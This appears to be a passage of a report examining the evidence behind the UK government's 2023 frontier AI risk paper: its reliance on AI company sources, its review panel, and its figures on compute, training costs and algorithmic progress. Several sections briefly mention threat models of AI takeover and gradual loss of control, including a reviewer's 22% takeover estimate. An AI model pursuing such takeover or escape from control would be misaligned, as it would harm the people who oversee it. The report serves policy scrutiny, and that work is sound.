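| Direct robots | Google and outside researchers |
| Analyse data | An academic economist |
| Answer questions about images | OpenAI |
| Solve competition maths problems | Google and outside researchers |
| Summarise long documents | Anthropic, plus an editorial in *Nature* |

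For five of the twelve tasks, the evidence comes entirely from work by OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor. Summarising documents is almost a sixth case, because the *Nature* editorial cited for it discusses how scientists should use such tools and doesn't test them. Epoch AI compiled the timeline of notable achievements, but all eight entries cite work by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or Microsoft.

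This matters most where outsiders couldn't properly check the result. As evidence that models can reason, the drafters said that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain jokes nobody had told before. But only Google could search PaLM's training data for similar jokes. Similarly, anyone could set GPT-4 an exam in 2023, but only OpenAI knew which questions were in its training data. In Annex A, GO-Science warned that the usual checks may miss test questions in the training data, which would inflate the scores. The main paper has no such warning, although it mentions that models do worse when questions are reworded to be less like their training data. Its comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on calculus has no note giving its source, but presumably comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4.

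Companies' documents can still be good evidence, especially when they record failures, which a company has no obvious reason to invent. Both the main paper and Annex A cite the GPT-4 technical report. The main paper uses it to show that models do well in exams. GO-Science also reported that GPT-4 came in the top 11% on the maths section of the SAT, an American university entrance test, but in the bottom 20% on a harder maths competition. GO-Science took another example from OpenAI's system card for the version of GPT-4 that reads images. That model correctly recognised a death cap mushroom but mistook the chemical structure of xylazine, an animal sedative, for vitamin B1.

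The main paper cites the same system card only for an example of a model that handles more than text, and the GPT-4 system card only for a description of fine-tuning. The GPT-4 card also describes what happened when outside experts tested whether GPT-4 could help with weapons and hacking. This was directly relevant to the chapter on misuse, but the chapter's notes don't mention it.

Some findings from AI companies are evidence of a risk and also good publicity for the product. In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, people could tell the largest model's text from human writing only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The drafters cited this as a reason to worry about disinformation. It also showed customers that the model wrote well, so it's hard to say which way OpenAI's interests would have biased the result.

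### What executives said

The drafters used executives' remarks mostly for costs and ambitions. They wrote that the best models cost tens of millions of pounds to develop, citing a report in *Wired* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million. At the time, $100 million was about £82 million, so the two statements are consistent only if GPT-4 cost less than about $120 million. Note 89 gives $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4, without a source. Both figures could be right, because training compute is only part of the cost of development, but the drafters didn't explain the difference.

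According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness, presumably Matt Clifford, gave MPs a third figure after the summit, saying GPT-4 was "rumoured" to have cost about $60 million to train. If one of the people in charge of the summit was relying on a rumour, OpenAI had probably not told the government what it spent. But he may have known the real figure and been unable to repeat it.

The forecast that costs would reach billions relies partly on an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He knew what his company planned to spend, but he was also trying to raise the money.

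Note 150 has a similar problem. It quotes a plan that Anthropic wrote for investors, obtained by the news site TechCrunch. Anthropic predicted that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The paper uses this to support a cautious statement that an early lead "might grow over time". The plan shows what Anthropic was telling investors, but it's weak evidence about the market because a company raising money has a strong incentive to say that latecomers will lose. GO-Science estimated in 2026 that open-weight models were about three months behind, which doesn't suggest that the leaders have built an uncatchable lead so far.

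The weakest use of an executive's remarks is in the part on disinformation. The drafters wrote that messages aimed at individuals are more persuasive than those aimed at groups, and cited only a news report of a public appearance by Altman. Researchers can test by experiment how people respond to messages, and Altman's knowledge of the models doesn't make his opinion a substitute for that evidence.

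Executives are the right source for what their companies want. The paper said that leading companies were trying to build AI that outperforms people at most valuable work and thought they might succeed within the decade. It cited OpenAI's charter and a press interview with Demis Hassabis.

### Company staff, and GO-Science's warnings

The 15 people from AI and technology companies named in Annex A could have told GO-Science things that nobody outside their companies knew, but there is little sign that they did. GO-Science expected systems with better planning and memory before 2024, and its sources were two online articles about Google's plans, including the launch of its Gemini model. Seven of the contributors worked at Google DeepMind, which was building Gemini. Either they said nothing about it or GO-Science couldn't publish what they said. GO-Science also expected the next generation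 of models to use about ten times as much compute. It gave no source, so the estimate may have come from company staff.

GO-Science acknowledged in the UK government's Annex A that AI developers might know more than anyone else about when their next models would arrive and what those models could do. But many of the experts who said AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, and independent experts generally couldn't examine how the models worked. Companies also need investors and users, and a reputation for building powerful models helps attract both. GO-Science thought it "highly likely" (80 to 90% on the annex's probability scale) that these incentives affected what industry figures said in public and in private, presumably including what they told GO-Science.

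GO-Science had similar doubts about developers' own tests, which were usually the most extensive but had limited peer review. Companies often released their documentation before outsiders had checked it. GO-Science added that some companies had promised the US government to involve more outside experts. However, its own list of improvements in generative AI during 2023 relies heavily on company announcements. Six of the list's seven references are to OpenAI, Meta, Midjourney or Roblox.

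The drafters applied much less of this caution in the main paper. They did use the word "claimed" for Altman's statement about the cost of GPT-4, and they called some of Microsoft's examples of reasoning "putative". They also said that safety testing was ad hoc and that competition might lead companies to neglect safety, but they never pointed out that competition might also affect what companies say about their models. They reported that companies believed they might build very advanced AI this decade without mentioning the companies' commercial interest, although they did give the sceptics' view straight afterwards.

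The main paper says in one of its headings that frontier AI could be more capable than evaluations indicate, because users keep finding abilities that developers missed. GO-Science was more concerned that tests could make models look better than they were. Both errors can happen, but the main paper covers the first in much more detail.

Executives' warnings about their own products are harder to assess. The drafters cited a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction as evidence that many experts feared a catastrophic loss of control. Its signatories included the chief executives of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In his October speech, Sunak argued that leaders had to take these risks seriously because so many of the biggest developers were warning about them. Such warnings may be more credible than ordinary publicity, because they invite regulation and could put off customers. But GO-Science's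 point about investors applies here too, because saying that a technology could end humanity also makes it sound very powerful. The drafters' case didn't depend on the executives, since the drafters also cited Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the more than 100 professors who signed the same statement.

### The promise of early access

Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Less than three weeks later, he announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that the companies had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. He said this would help build better tests and understand the models' opportunities and risks. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged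 sword* (2023) pointed out that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

Anyone could already pay to use GPT-4, so the promise added little unless it meant earlier or deeper access than the public had. Early access would let officials test a model before the public could use it. They might also want deeper access, such as a copy of the model's weights. Most outsiders use a model through an API, an interface for sending questions and receiving answers, so they see only its output. With the weights, testers can also study how the model works inside and train it further, which helps them find out what a thief could do with it.

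In its report of 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce said the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of that month the *Financial Times* reported that the two sides were still negotiating. Two articles summarise that story. Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies’ Technology* (2023) says the companies had no obligation to share the technology and feared exposing trade secrets or attracting hackers. Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* adds that Anthropic saw serious security problems in sharing weights and was looking at giving access through an API instead. Anthropic's concern was reasonable, since the main paper itself says that developers needed to invest much more in security to keep out the best-resourced attackers, and a copy of the weights held by the government would also have needed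 protection.

The government's statements in late October about its access to AI models are hard to reconcile. On 26 October Sunak said that companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". In the same speech he said that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, which overlooked ARC Evals' work with OpenAI and Anthropic. Four days later the Frontier AI Taskforce wrote that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure" this access. Perhaps the government had some access by then, for example through an API, and was negotiating for more. Neither Sunak nor the Taskforce named a model that officials had received early or described a test they had run on one.

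Testing before release seems to have started after the main paper came out. The *Third progress report* from UK AISI, which the Taskforce had become, lists such testing among the things done since October. Politico's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024) dates that report to February 2024. The AI Safety Newsletter later relayed a Politico report that only Google DeepMind had shared a model before release, and that Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without giving the institute a chance to test it first. This account may be incomplete, because companies and governments tend to keep arrangements for unreleased models secret.

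Nothing in the UK government's main paper seems to have come from privileged access. The drafters described no government tests and no unreleased models. Their statement that models' abilities might be greater than "we have been able to assess" probably doesn't refer to testing by officials, because the passage that follows is about surprises that researchers and users had found, and the drafters said elsewhere that the government had little capacity to check models. Officials may have learned things in confidence that influenced their judgement or went into Annex B, but readers have no way of knowing.

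### The safety policies of 27 October

Six companies published their safety policies two days after the government published the main paper. LBC's *ChatGPT maker among AI firms to publish safety policies in transparency push* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Donelan, the technology secretary, had asked for the policies in September, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023).

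The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) explains that the request covered nine areas of safety. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will monitor, whom it will tell if it finds them, and how dangerous a model must become before the company slows or stops work on it. On the same day, the government published its own paper on practices that companies could adopt.

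The main paper doesn't cite these policies, although they came out in the same week and at the request of the same department. Officials might have seen drafts, but the text shows no sign of this. The closest thing to a company policy in the notes is OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

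The policies would have been useful for the main paper's discussion of safety standards, since they set out what each company said it was doing or planned to do. They would have been much less useful as evidence of what the models could do. The main paper could have cited at least one such policy, because Anthropic had published its plan for responsible scaling in September.

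## Who reviewed the draft, and what did the review change?

Eight outside experts commented on a draft of the main paper. They disagreed with each other about how seriously to take the danger of human extinction, so they were a better check on the drafters than a like-minded group would have been. But the drafters were free to ignore their comments, and the government hasn't published the comments or its replies. A few passages read as though a reviewer had asked for them, but other features of the text suggest that the reviewers had limited influence or never saw the finished notes.

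### The eight reviewers

| Reviewer | Post in October 2023 | Other connection with the government's work |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal and scientific director of Mila | Member of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board |
| Sara Hooker | Head of Cohere for AI, the non-profit research lab of the AI company Cohere | Co-author of the July 2023 white paper on regulating frontier AI |
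| Arvind Narayanan | Professor of computer science at Princeton | None known |
| William Isaac | Research scientist working on ethics at Google DeepMind | Seven colleagues contributed to Annex A |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) | Member of the Taskforce's advisory board |
| Irene Solaiman | Policy lead at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | None known |
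| Alexander Babuta | Director of the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute | A colleague contributed to Annex A |
| John McDermid | Professor of safety at the University of York | Contributed to Annex A himself |

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Three of the eight reviewers had taken public positions on the statement, including Bengio, who signed it.

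According to *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk* (Brownell, 2023), Hooker told an audience in Toronto that June that she didn't sign the statement partly because it was so short. It could be read aloud in full during a panel discussion, and she didn't think policy should be made that way. She wanted researchers to get better at explaining AI's present risks and benefits to policymakers.

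Narayanan argued against the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). He and his co-authors accepted that recent progress had perhaps made it more likely that some future system would wipe out humanity, but they thought other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that a reckless or malicious person with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, and much sooner. They also suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI would require a scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, governments should first deal with the harms they could already study, and build institutions that would also be useful against later ones. They were wary of the industry leaders who had signed, because the regulations those leaders proposed would further entrench their own power.

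Christiano was at the other end of the range. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He described these as rough guesses that changed from day to day, and advised people not to defer to them. Even so, he was clearly not among the many experts who, according to GO-Science, considered an existential threat highly unlikely.

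Bengio's position in September was closer to what the government eventually wrote. UKTN (2023) quotes him as saying that massive investment had gone into improving AI's capabilities but "not nearly enough" into protecting the public, whether through safety research or governance. The main paper concludes that more research into the risks is needed.

The other four worked on narrower questions. Isaac and Solaiman studied the ethics and social effects of AI. McDermid works in safety engineering, where researchers study what evidence would show that a machine such as an aircraft or a self-driving car is safe enough to use. Babuta's centre studies technology and national security. In December 2023 it published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, in which Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) warned that generative AI could create security risks even where nobody meant any harm, and called for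 evaluations of the social setting as well as the technology. Babuta wasn't an author, but the report gives some idea of how his centre approached the subject.

The eight reviewers were a good spread for a panel of that size, and their views on extinction were probably more balanced than chance would have produced. Whoever chose them seems to have wanted both sides of that argument. But no reviewer specialised in biology or chemistry, although biological and chemical weapons are among the gravest dangers in the paper and the drafters relied on an unpublished report for that subject. There was also no economist to check the passages on jobs. All eight reviewers worked for institutions in Britain or North America, whereas the summit's participants included China, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

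### What the government asked of them

The UK government thanked the panel on the first page and added that its members "only provided comments for consideration". The paper doesn't represent their views. On the paper's publication page, the government gave the panel more prominence by naming all eight members, describing them as "leading minds" and mentioning Bengio's Turing Prize, the highest award in computing. Both descriptions can be accurate, but a reader who sees only the publication page could easily think the eight had approved the text.

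The disclaimer is ordinary and protects the reviewers as much as the government. Narayanan, for example, presumably wouldn't have wanted people to think he endorsed everything in the chapter on loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) include a similar disclaimer in the latest *International AI Safety Report*, which doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual contributor.

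A bigger difficulty is that the government disclosed little about the review. It didn't say when the reviewers received the draft, how long they had, whether they saw the notes or the annexes, or whether they saw the draft again after the drafters changed it. Neither Narayanan nor Hooker appears to have talked publicly about the review since. Without their comments, nobody outside the process can tell whether a reviewer approved of a passage or objected and was overruled.

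The panel may also have been unable to check some of the evidence. Hogarth wrote in 2024 that the government's publication had included "previously classified information". He presumably meant Annex B, the main paper's only source for its near-certain warning about less sophisticated attackers. The government probably did not show most of the reviewers the underlying intelligence, and without it they could test that warning no better than an ordinary reader could.

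### How independent were they?

The government called all eight reviewers "external experts". None was a civil servant, but the Frontier AI Taskforce had announced two of them, Bengio and Christiano, as members of its advisory board seven weeks before the paper came out. The government didn't mention either appointment when it published the paper. The Taskforce probably helped to write the paper, and if so, Bengio and Christiano were reviewing the work of a unit they already advised.

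Christiano's second connection was through ARC Evals, which had grown out of his research centre. It was one of the Taskforce's first partners and was going to help it assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit. A paper arguing for more research and testing suited ARC Evals, and it suited nearly everyone else on the panel too, since most of them did research on AI or ran places that did. That is a weak reason for suspicion, because any panel of scientists will tend to favour more science. But if the panel did agree with the paper's main conclusion, their agreement is little evidence for it.

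McDermid is the only reviewer whom GO-Science also named in the acknowledgements to the UK government's Annex A. The acknowledgements also named colleagues of three other reviewers, Isaac (Google DeepMind), Hooker (Cohere) and Babuta (the Alan Turing Institute), so half the panel came from organisations that had already contributed to the government's research that year. The two documents therefore don't amount to checks by two separate groups of experts, although most of the individuals were different.

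Three reviewers worked for AI companies or, in Hooker's case, a company's non-profit lab. Isaac's employer developed some of the models the paper was about. Hugging Face depends on people sharing models openly, which governments were considering restricting. There is no evidence that these interests affected the reviewers' advice. But journals normally expect authors, and often reviewers, to declare such interests, and the main paper has no declarations.

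These ties are easy to overstate, because in 2023 few people knew the most advanced models well and had no connection with a developer, a funder or a government. Excluding everyone with a connection would have excluded most of the relevant knowledge. But the government could easily have printed each reviewer's employer and official roles.

### Reviewers' own work in the notes

The paper cites writing by at least two of the eight reviewers. Note 262 cites Christiano's forum post "What Failure Looks Like", and notes 152 and 239 cite work by Solaiman and others on the social effects of AI models. The drafters also cited Bengio's signature on the extinction statement as evidence.

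One innocent explanation for this overlap is that the government chose people who knew the subject. A department that wants a passage on social effects checked will naturally ask someone who has published on social effects, and it would be strange to then leave out that person's work.

Alternatively, the same small group may have supplied the arguments and then vouched for them. How much this matters depends on what the citation is for. Solaiman's work is part of a large literature, so other researchers had already been able to test her conclusions. But Christiano's post is one of the main sources for the idea that people might lose control gradually. He could tell the drafters whether they had described his argument correctly, but he was a poor judge of whether it was right.

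Hooker and Narayanan were better placed to do that, and a panel with real disagreements should have been most useful here. Yet the chapter on loss of control has only one sceptical source. The drafters cited the extinction statement in it but not the reply by Lazar and colleagues, which a member of their own panel had co-written. Readers of the chapter learn that Bengio was worried, but not that two of his fellow reviewers had publicly rejected the statement he signed.

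### Possible traces of the review

The drafters often set out both sides of a dispute, and the law firm Wiggin noted in its summary that they acknowledged expert disagreement in several places. One example is the passage on whether models reason or mostly rely on memory and simple rules of thumb. The drafters give one piece of evidence for reasoning, PaLM's explanations of new jokes, and three for the other view, including that models use shortcuts that would fail on similar problems and sometimes can't apply information from their training data in very basic ways. Narayanan might well have asked for such a passage, given his newsletter on exaggerated claims about AI, which Matsakis (2023) profiled in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*.

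Other caveats are similar. The drafters described cases in which an ability seemed to appear suddenly as a model grew, then added that the interpretation of these cases was "contested". In the chapter on misuse, they warned, as a specialist would, that studies of biological misuse had not compared AI with an ordinary web search. If a novice could find the same instructions with a search engine, a model that provides them hasn't made the novice more dangerous.

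The introduction's remark that loss of trust is the overarching risk is an odder candidate for a change made in review. It looks like a late insertion, because the paper never develops it. A reviewer may have asked for it, but so may a minister or an official who thought the draft was too gloomy.

None of this can show who asked for the caveats. In Annex A, GO-Science also called the idea of sudden new abilities "contested" and described the same debate about reasoning and pattern matching. McDermid is the only panel member named as a contributor to that annex. Officials could therefore have taken the caveats from GO-Science or the research literature without prompting from the panel. Civil servants are also trained to write in this balanced way.

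Some evidence suggests that the review was light. It didn't correct the wrong date on Solaiman's paper or the missing name on Christiano's post. Both reviewers would probably have noticed these errors, since people tend to look for their own work in a list of references. They may have received a draft without finished notes or sent their corrections too late. The main paper also omits GO-Science's warning about exam questions in the training data, which a critic of AI hype would probably have wanted to include.

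The panel most likely improved the wording of some claims without changing the paper's structure or its choice of evidence. The summit was a few weeks away, which left little time for larger changes.

### Compared with a journal and with the international report

At a scientific journal, an editor who didn't write the article chooses the reviewers and can refuse to publish, and the authors normally have to answer each comment. The UK government was author, editor and publisher of the main paper, and it had a summit to prepare for, so rejection was never realistic. Many journals keep reviewers' comments private, as the government did, but the main paper had no independent person whose job was to make sure that the drafters had dealt with the objections.

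The government soon helped set up a more demanding process. On the second day of the summit, the countries present agreed to support an international report on the science of frontier AI, and Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it. According to the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the international report would summarise existing research without making policy recommendations, and participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel.

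Rules came in February 2024, when the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) required contributors' names to be public and the report to be transparent about their interests. The chair had the final say on content, including wording, but advisory panel members would see a near-final version and could have any remaining disagreement recorded in a footnote or an appendix. A similar rule in October 2023 would have let Hooker or Narayanan record any disagreement with the frontier AI risk paper.

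The project was also much larger. In *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*, Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues count 75 experts who contributed to the interim version of May 2024. About 100 contributed to the first full *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Planning for the 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, began a year before publication.

| | Main paper, October 2023 | International report, 2026 edition |
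|---|---|---|
| Writers | Officials, unnamed | More than 30 people, named, led by Bengio |
| Outside experts | 8 reviewers | More than 100 contributors |
| Control of the text | The UK government | The writing team, with the chair ultimately responsible |
| Governments' role | One government wrote and published it | More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers |
| Review | Comments from the panel of eight | Subject specialists first, then the advisers, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups |

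For the 2026 edition, specialists read early drafts of the sections on their own subjects before anyone reviewed the whole. The same step would have addressed the most serious gap in the British panel, because a biologist could have read the pages on biological weapons without having to judge the rest.

The international process also has limits. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", which leaves them nearly as free as the British drafters were, and the 2024 rules don't require anyone to publish the comments. The UK AI Security Institute, the Taskforce's successor, shares the secretariat's work with Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition. But the writers are academics and researchers whose names appear on the cover pages, and they have full discretion over the content.

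It is also unfair to hold a discussion paper written in weeks to the standard of a report that took a year. But publishing the reviewers' interests and letting them record a disagreement would have taken very little time, and the government adopted both ideas just over three months later.

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) lists three of the reviewers, Christiano, McDermid and Narayanan, as authors, and McDermid and Narayanan were still senior advisers in 2026. Narayanan stayed involved, which suggests that he didn't regard the 2023 review as a sham, though he may simply have preferred the new rules.

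## Do the sources support the paper's claims about AI progress?

Mostly they do, though the drafters got two numbers wrong. Four of the main paper's claims about progress are specific enough to check:

- The compute used in training had grown 55 million-fold in a decade.
- By about 2030 a single training run might cost more than $100 billion.
- Better algorithms were halving the compute needed each year.
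- Experts disagreed about when AI would match people.

The 55 million figure actually covers twelve years, and the cost forecast contains a multiplication error. The drafters were, if anything, too cautious about algorithms. Their claims about the sceptics have the weakest evidence.

Most of the evidence for the first three claims comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, or from people who worked with it. Epoch AI also produced many of the later figures. Agreement between the old and new figures is reassuring, but less so than if a separate group had repeated the work.

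### Growth in compute

The UK government wrote that the compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million "over the past decade". That is about sixfold a year, or a doubling every 4.7 months. The note cites Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems. The researchers either counted the operations that a model's design required or multiplied the training time by the speed of the hardware. Developers often left out the details, so the researchers sometimes had to guess which chip a developer had used, and often assumed that it ran at 10% of capacity, as Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) explains. Any one estimate could therefore be far from the true figure, but this matters less for a trend that spans many orders of magnitude.

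Sevilla and colleagues found that compute doubled every 5.6 months between 2010 and 2022, which they rounded to six. Over ten years, compute grows about a million times (2²⁰) if it doubles every six months, and about 2.8 million times if it doubles every 5.6 months. The main paper's number is about 20 times that second result.

The larger figure probably comes from a summary of the study by one of its authors. In a post with the same title as the study, Heim (2023) wrote that compute had grown "by a factor of 55 million over the last 12 years". This is correct, because doubling every 5.6 months for 144 months gives almost exactly 55 million. Somebody then seems to have changed 12 years to a decade, which makes a big difference when compute doubles about twice a year.

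The drafters could have caught this from their own notes. Note 73 says that spending on compute was tripling each year while the price of compute fell by about 30%. Together these imply that compute was growing about 4.3-fold a year (3 ÷ 0.7), or two million-fold in a decade.

The size of the growth also depends on which models one counts:

| Basis | Growth per year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
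| Main paper, text | 5.9× | 55 million |
| Main paper, note 73 | 4.3× | 2 million |
| Sevilla and colleagues, milestone systems, 2010–2022 | 4.4× | 2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010–2024 | 4.1× | 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models at any time, 2010–2024 | 5.3× | 17 million |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models since 2020 | 5× | 10 million |

The paper's figure is about right if it compares AlexNet, a famous image-recognition system of 2012, with GPT-4 in 2023. According to Epoch AI, compute grew by nearly eight orders of magnitude between the two, or a little under 100 million-fold. The drafters may have had this kind of comparison in mind, since their sentence contrasts systems that one researcher could train for a few pounds with systems costing many millions. But the study they cited measures a trend across many systems, and the result of comparing just two models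 depends heavily on which two are chosen. For example, Epoch AI writes on its page about the study that compute had grown 10 billion-fold since 2010. The doubling time of five to six months on the same page allows at most about 470 million-fold growth in twelve years, so the 10 billion figure presumably compares a very small early system with a very large late one.

The drafters also left out evidence of slower growth. Sevilla and colleagues identified a separate group of very large models, starting with the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled only about every ten months. These were the models closest to what the paper calls frontier AI. The main analysis included only 16 of them, and the researchers warned that the slowdown might be noise. In 2024, with three times as much data, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found a milder slowdown around 2018,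 to growth of about 4.2 times a year. Leaving out the ten-month figure therefore did little harm in the end, but the drafters should have told readers about it in 2023.

The drafters expected rapid growth in training compute to continue for several years, and it seems to have done so. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. However, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high. Henshall (2023), in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down*, gives an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much, whereas three years of fivefold growth would have meant 125 times as much. Other models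 may well have followed the trend, but a company could evidently reach the frontier without doing so.

### The cost of a training run

To sustain the growth past 2030, the UK government wrote, developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on the compute for a single training run. Note 89 gives the working. It starts with $50 million for GPT-4 and assumes that spending triples every year for seven years:

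| Year | Compute for one training run |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $50 million |
| 2024 | $150 million |
| 2025 | $450 million |
| 2026 | $1.35 billion |
| 2027 | $4.05 billion |
| 2028 | $12.15 billion |
| 2029 | $36.45 billion |
| 2030 | $109.35 billion |

The note's figure is $150 billion. Perhaps somebody calculated it in their head, rounding two triplings from a factor of nine to a factor of ten. Seven triplings would then multiply $50 million by 3,000 instead of 2,187, giving exactly $150 billion.

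The mistake hardly affects the argument. Neither $109 billion (about £90 billion at the exchange rate of the time) nor $150 billion (about £123 billion) is "hundreds of billions of pounds". But the text is about the years after 2030, and tripling the $109 billion once more gives $328 billion, or roughly £270 billion.

The projection depends more on its assumptions than on its arithmetic. Altman's figure for GPT-4 was more than twice the note's starting point. A forum post, *Report on frontier model training*, used public information on spending and investment to put GPT-4's total cost much higher, at half a billion dollars, against a more usual estimate of about $60 million. But if costs do triple every year, a starting figure ten times higher brings the $109 billion run forward by only about two years.

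The growth rate makes a much bigger difference. In June 2024, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* reported that the cost of training frontier models had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and would pass $1 billion by 2027. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the growth at 3.5 times a year. Starting from the same $50 million, these rates lead to very different costs in 2030:

| Growth per year | Cost of one run in 2030 |
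|---|---|
| 2× | $6.4 billion |
| 3× | $109 billion |
| 3.5× | $322 billion |

The drafters gave only one rate, and they had reason to be careful with it. In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, which they cited in two other notes, Ben Cottier warned that his historical growth rates were not his overall best guess about the future. His methods rested on strong simplifying assumptions, and he based costs on the price of buying hardware, which often gave results about a tenth of those based on renting it.

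*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, need 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion in hardware. This doesn't confirm the note, because $200 billion is the price of a machine that its owner can use for many training runs and for serving customers. If a company kept the machine for three years and spent four months of that time training one model, the model's share of the hardware cost would be about $22 billion.

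Companies can afford the amounts the note implies so far. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A $1.35 billion training run, the note's figure for 2026, would be about 3% of a year's spending at that rate. This doesn't show that Anthropic or anyone else paid that much for one run, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that many good models cost less.

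The drafters expected two obstacles after 2030, money and a shortage of good training data. Forecasts about data have become somewhat less pessimistic. Epoch AI's researchers had predicted that developers would run out of high-quality text by 2026, according to Henshall. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up all the public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. The drafters' "past 2030" falls within that range.

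### Better algorithms

Developers can also get more out of the compute they have. The UK government wrote that each year, better algorithms had "roughly halved" the compute needed for vision and language models. It cited two published studies and, for language models, a "forthcoming analysis by Epoch".

The published studies don't agree closely on how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that "effective compute" grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, meaning that developers would have needed that much more compute to match 2018's results by scaling up 2012's models. Using more compute accounted for a factor of 300,000, which leaves a factor of 25 for better algorithms, or a halving about every 15 or 16 months. In machine translation, though, the same study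 found a 60-fold gain in three years, a halving every six months. The other published study, on computer vision, found a halving every nine months. One year is a fair round number for this range, though slightly slow.

The unpublished analysis came out in March 2024, about four months after the summit. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It used a fitted formula to separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger models and more data. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This was similar to the result for computer vision, as the drafters had said it would be.

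If the compute needed halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 33,000 over a decade, compared with about 1,000 if it halves every twelve months. The paper's twelve-month rate is within the confidence interval, so one can't call it wrong, but the central estimate of eight months suggests that the paper understated the pace.

More recent research also casts doubt on whether a single rate of algorithmic progress makes sense. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the gains from better algorithms depend on how much compute a developer has. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small models,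 trained with around 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms might have cut the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold improvement from hardware over the same period.

If so, "halved each year" is an average over long quiet periods and a couple of big jumps. The trend describes the largest developers much better than it describes a university laboratory. The drafters used it to argue that compute might not limit progress after 2030. That argument is about the largest developers, so the trend's weaker fit to small groups matters less than it would in a forecast of what those groups could do. But if gains come in jumps, the timing of the next big one would be hard to predict.

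Estimates of the gain in algorithmic efficiency have generally risen since 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every four and a half months.

| Estimate | Time for the compute needed to halve |
|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, overall, 2012–2018 | 15–16 months |
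| Hernandez and Brown, machine translation | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, computer vision | 9 months |
| Main paper, October 2023 | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | 8 months (5–14) |
| Ho and others, December 2025 | about 4.6 months |

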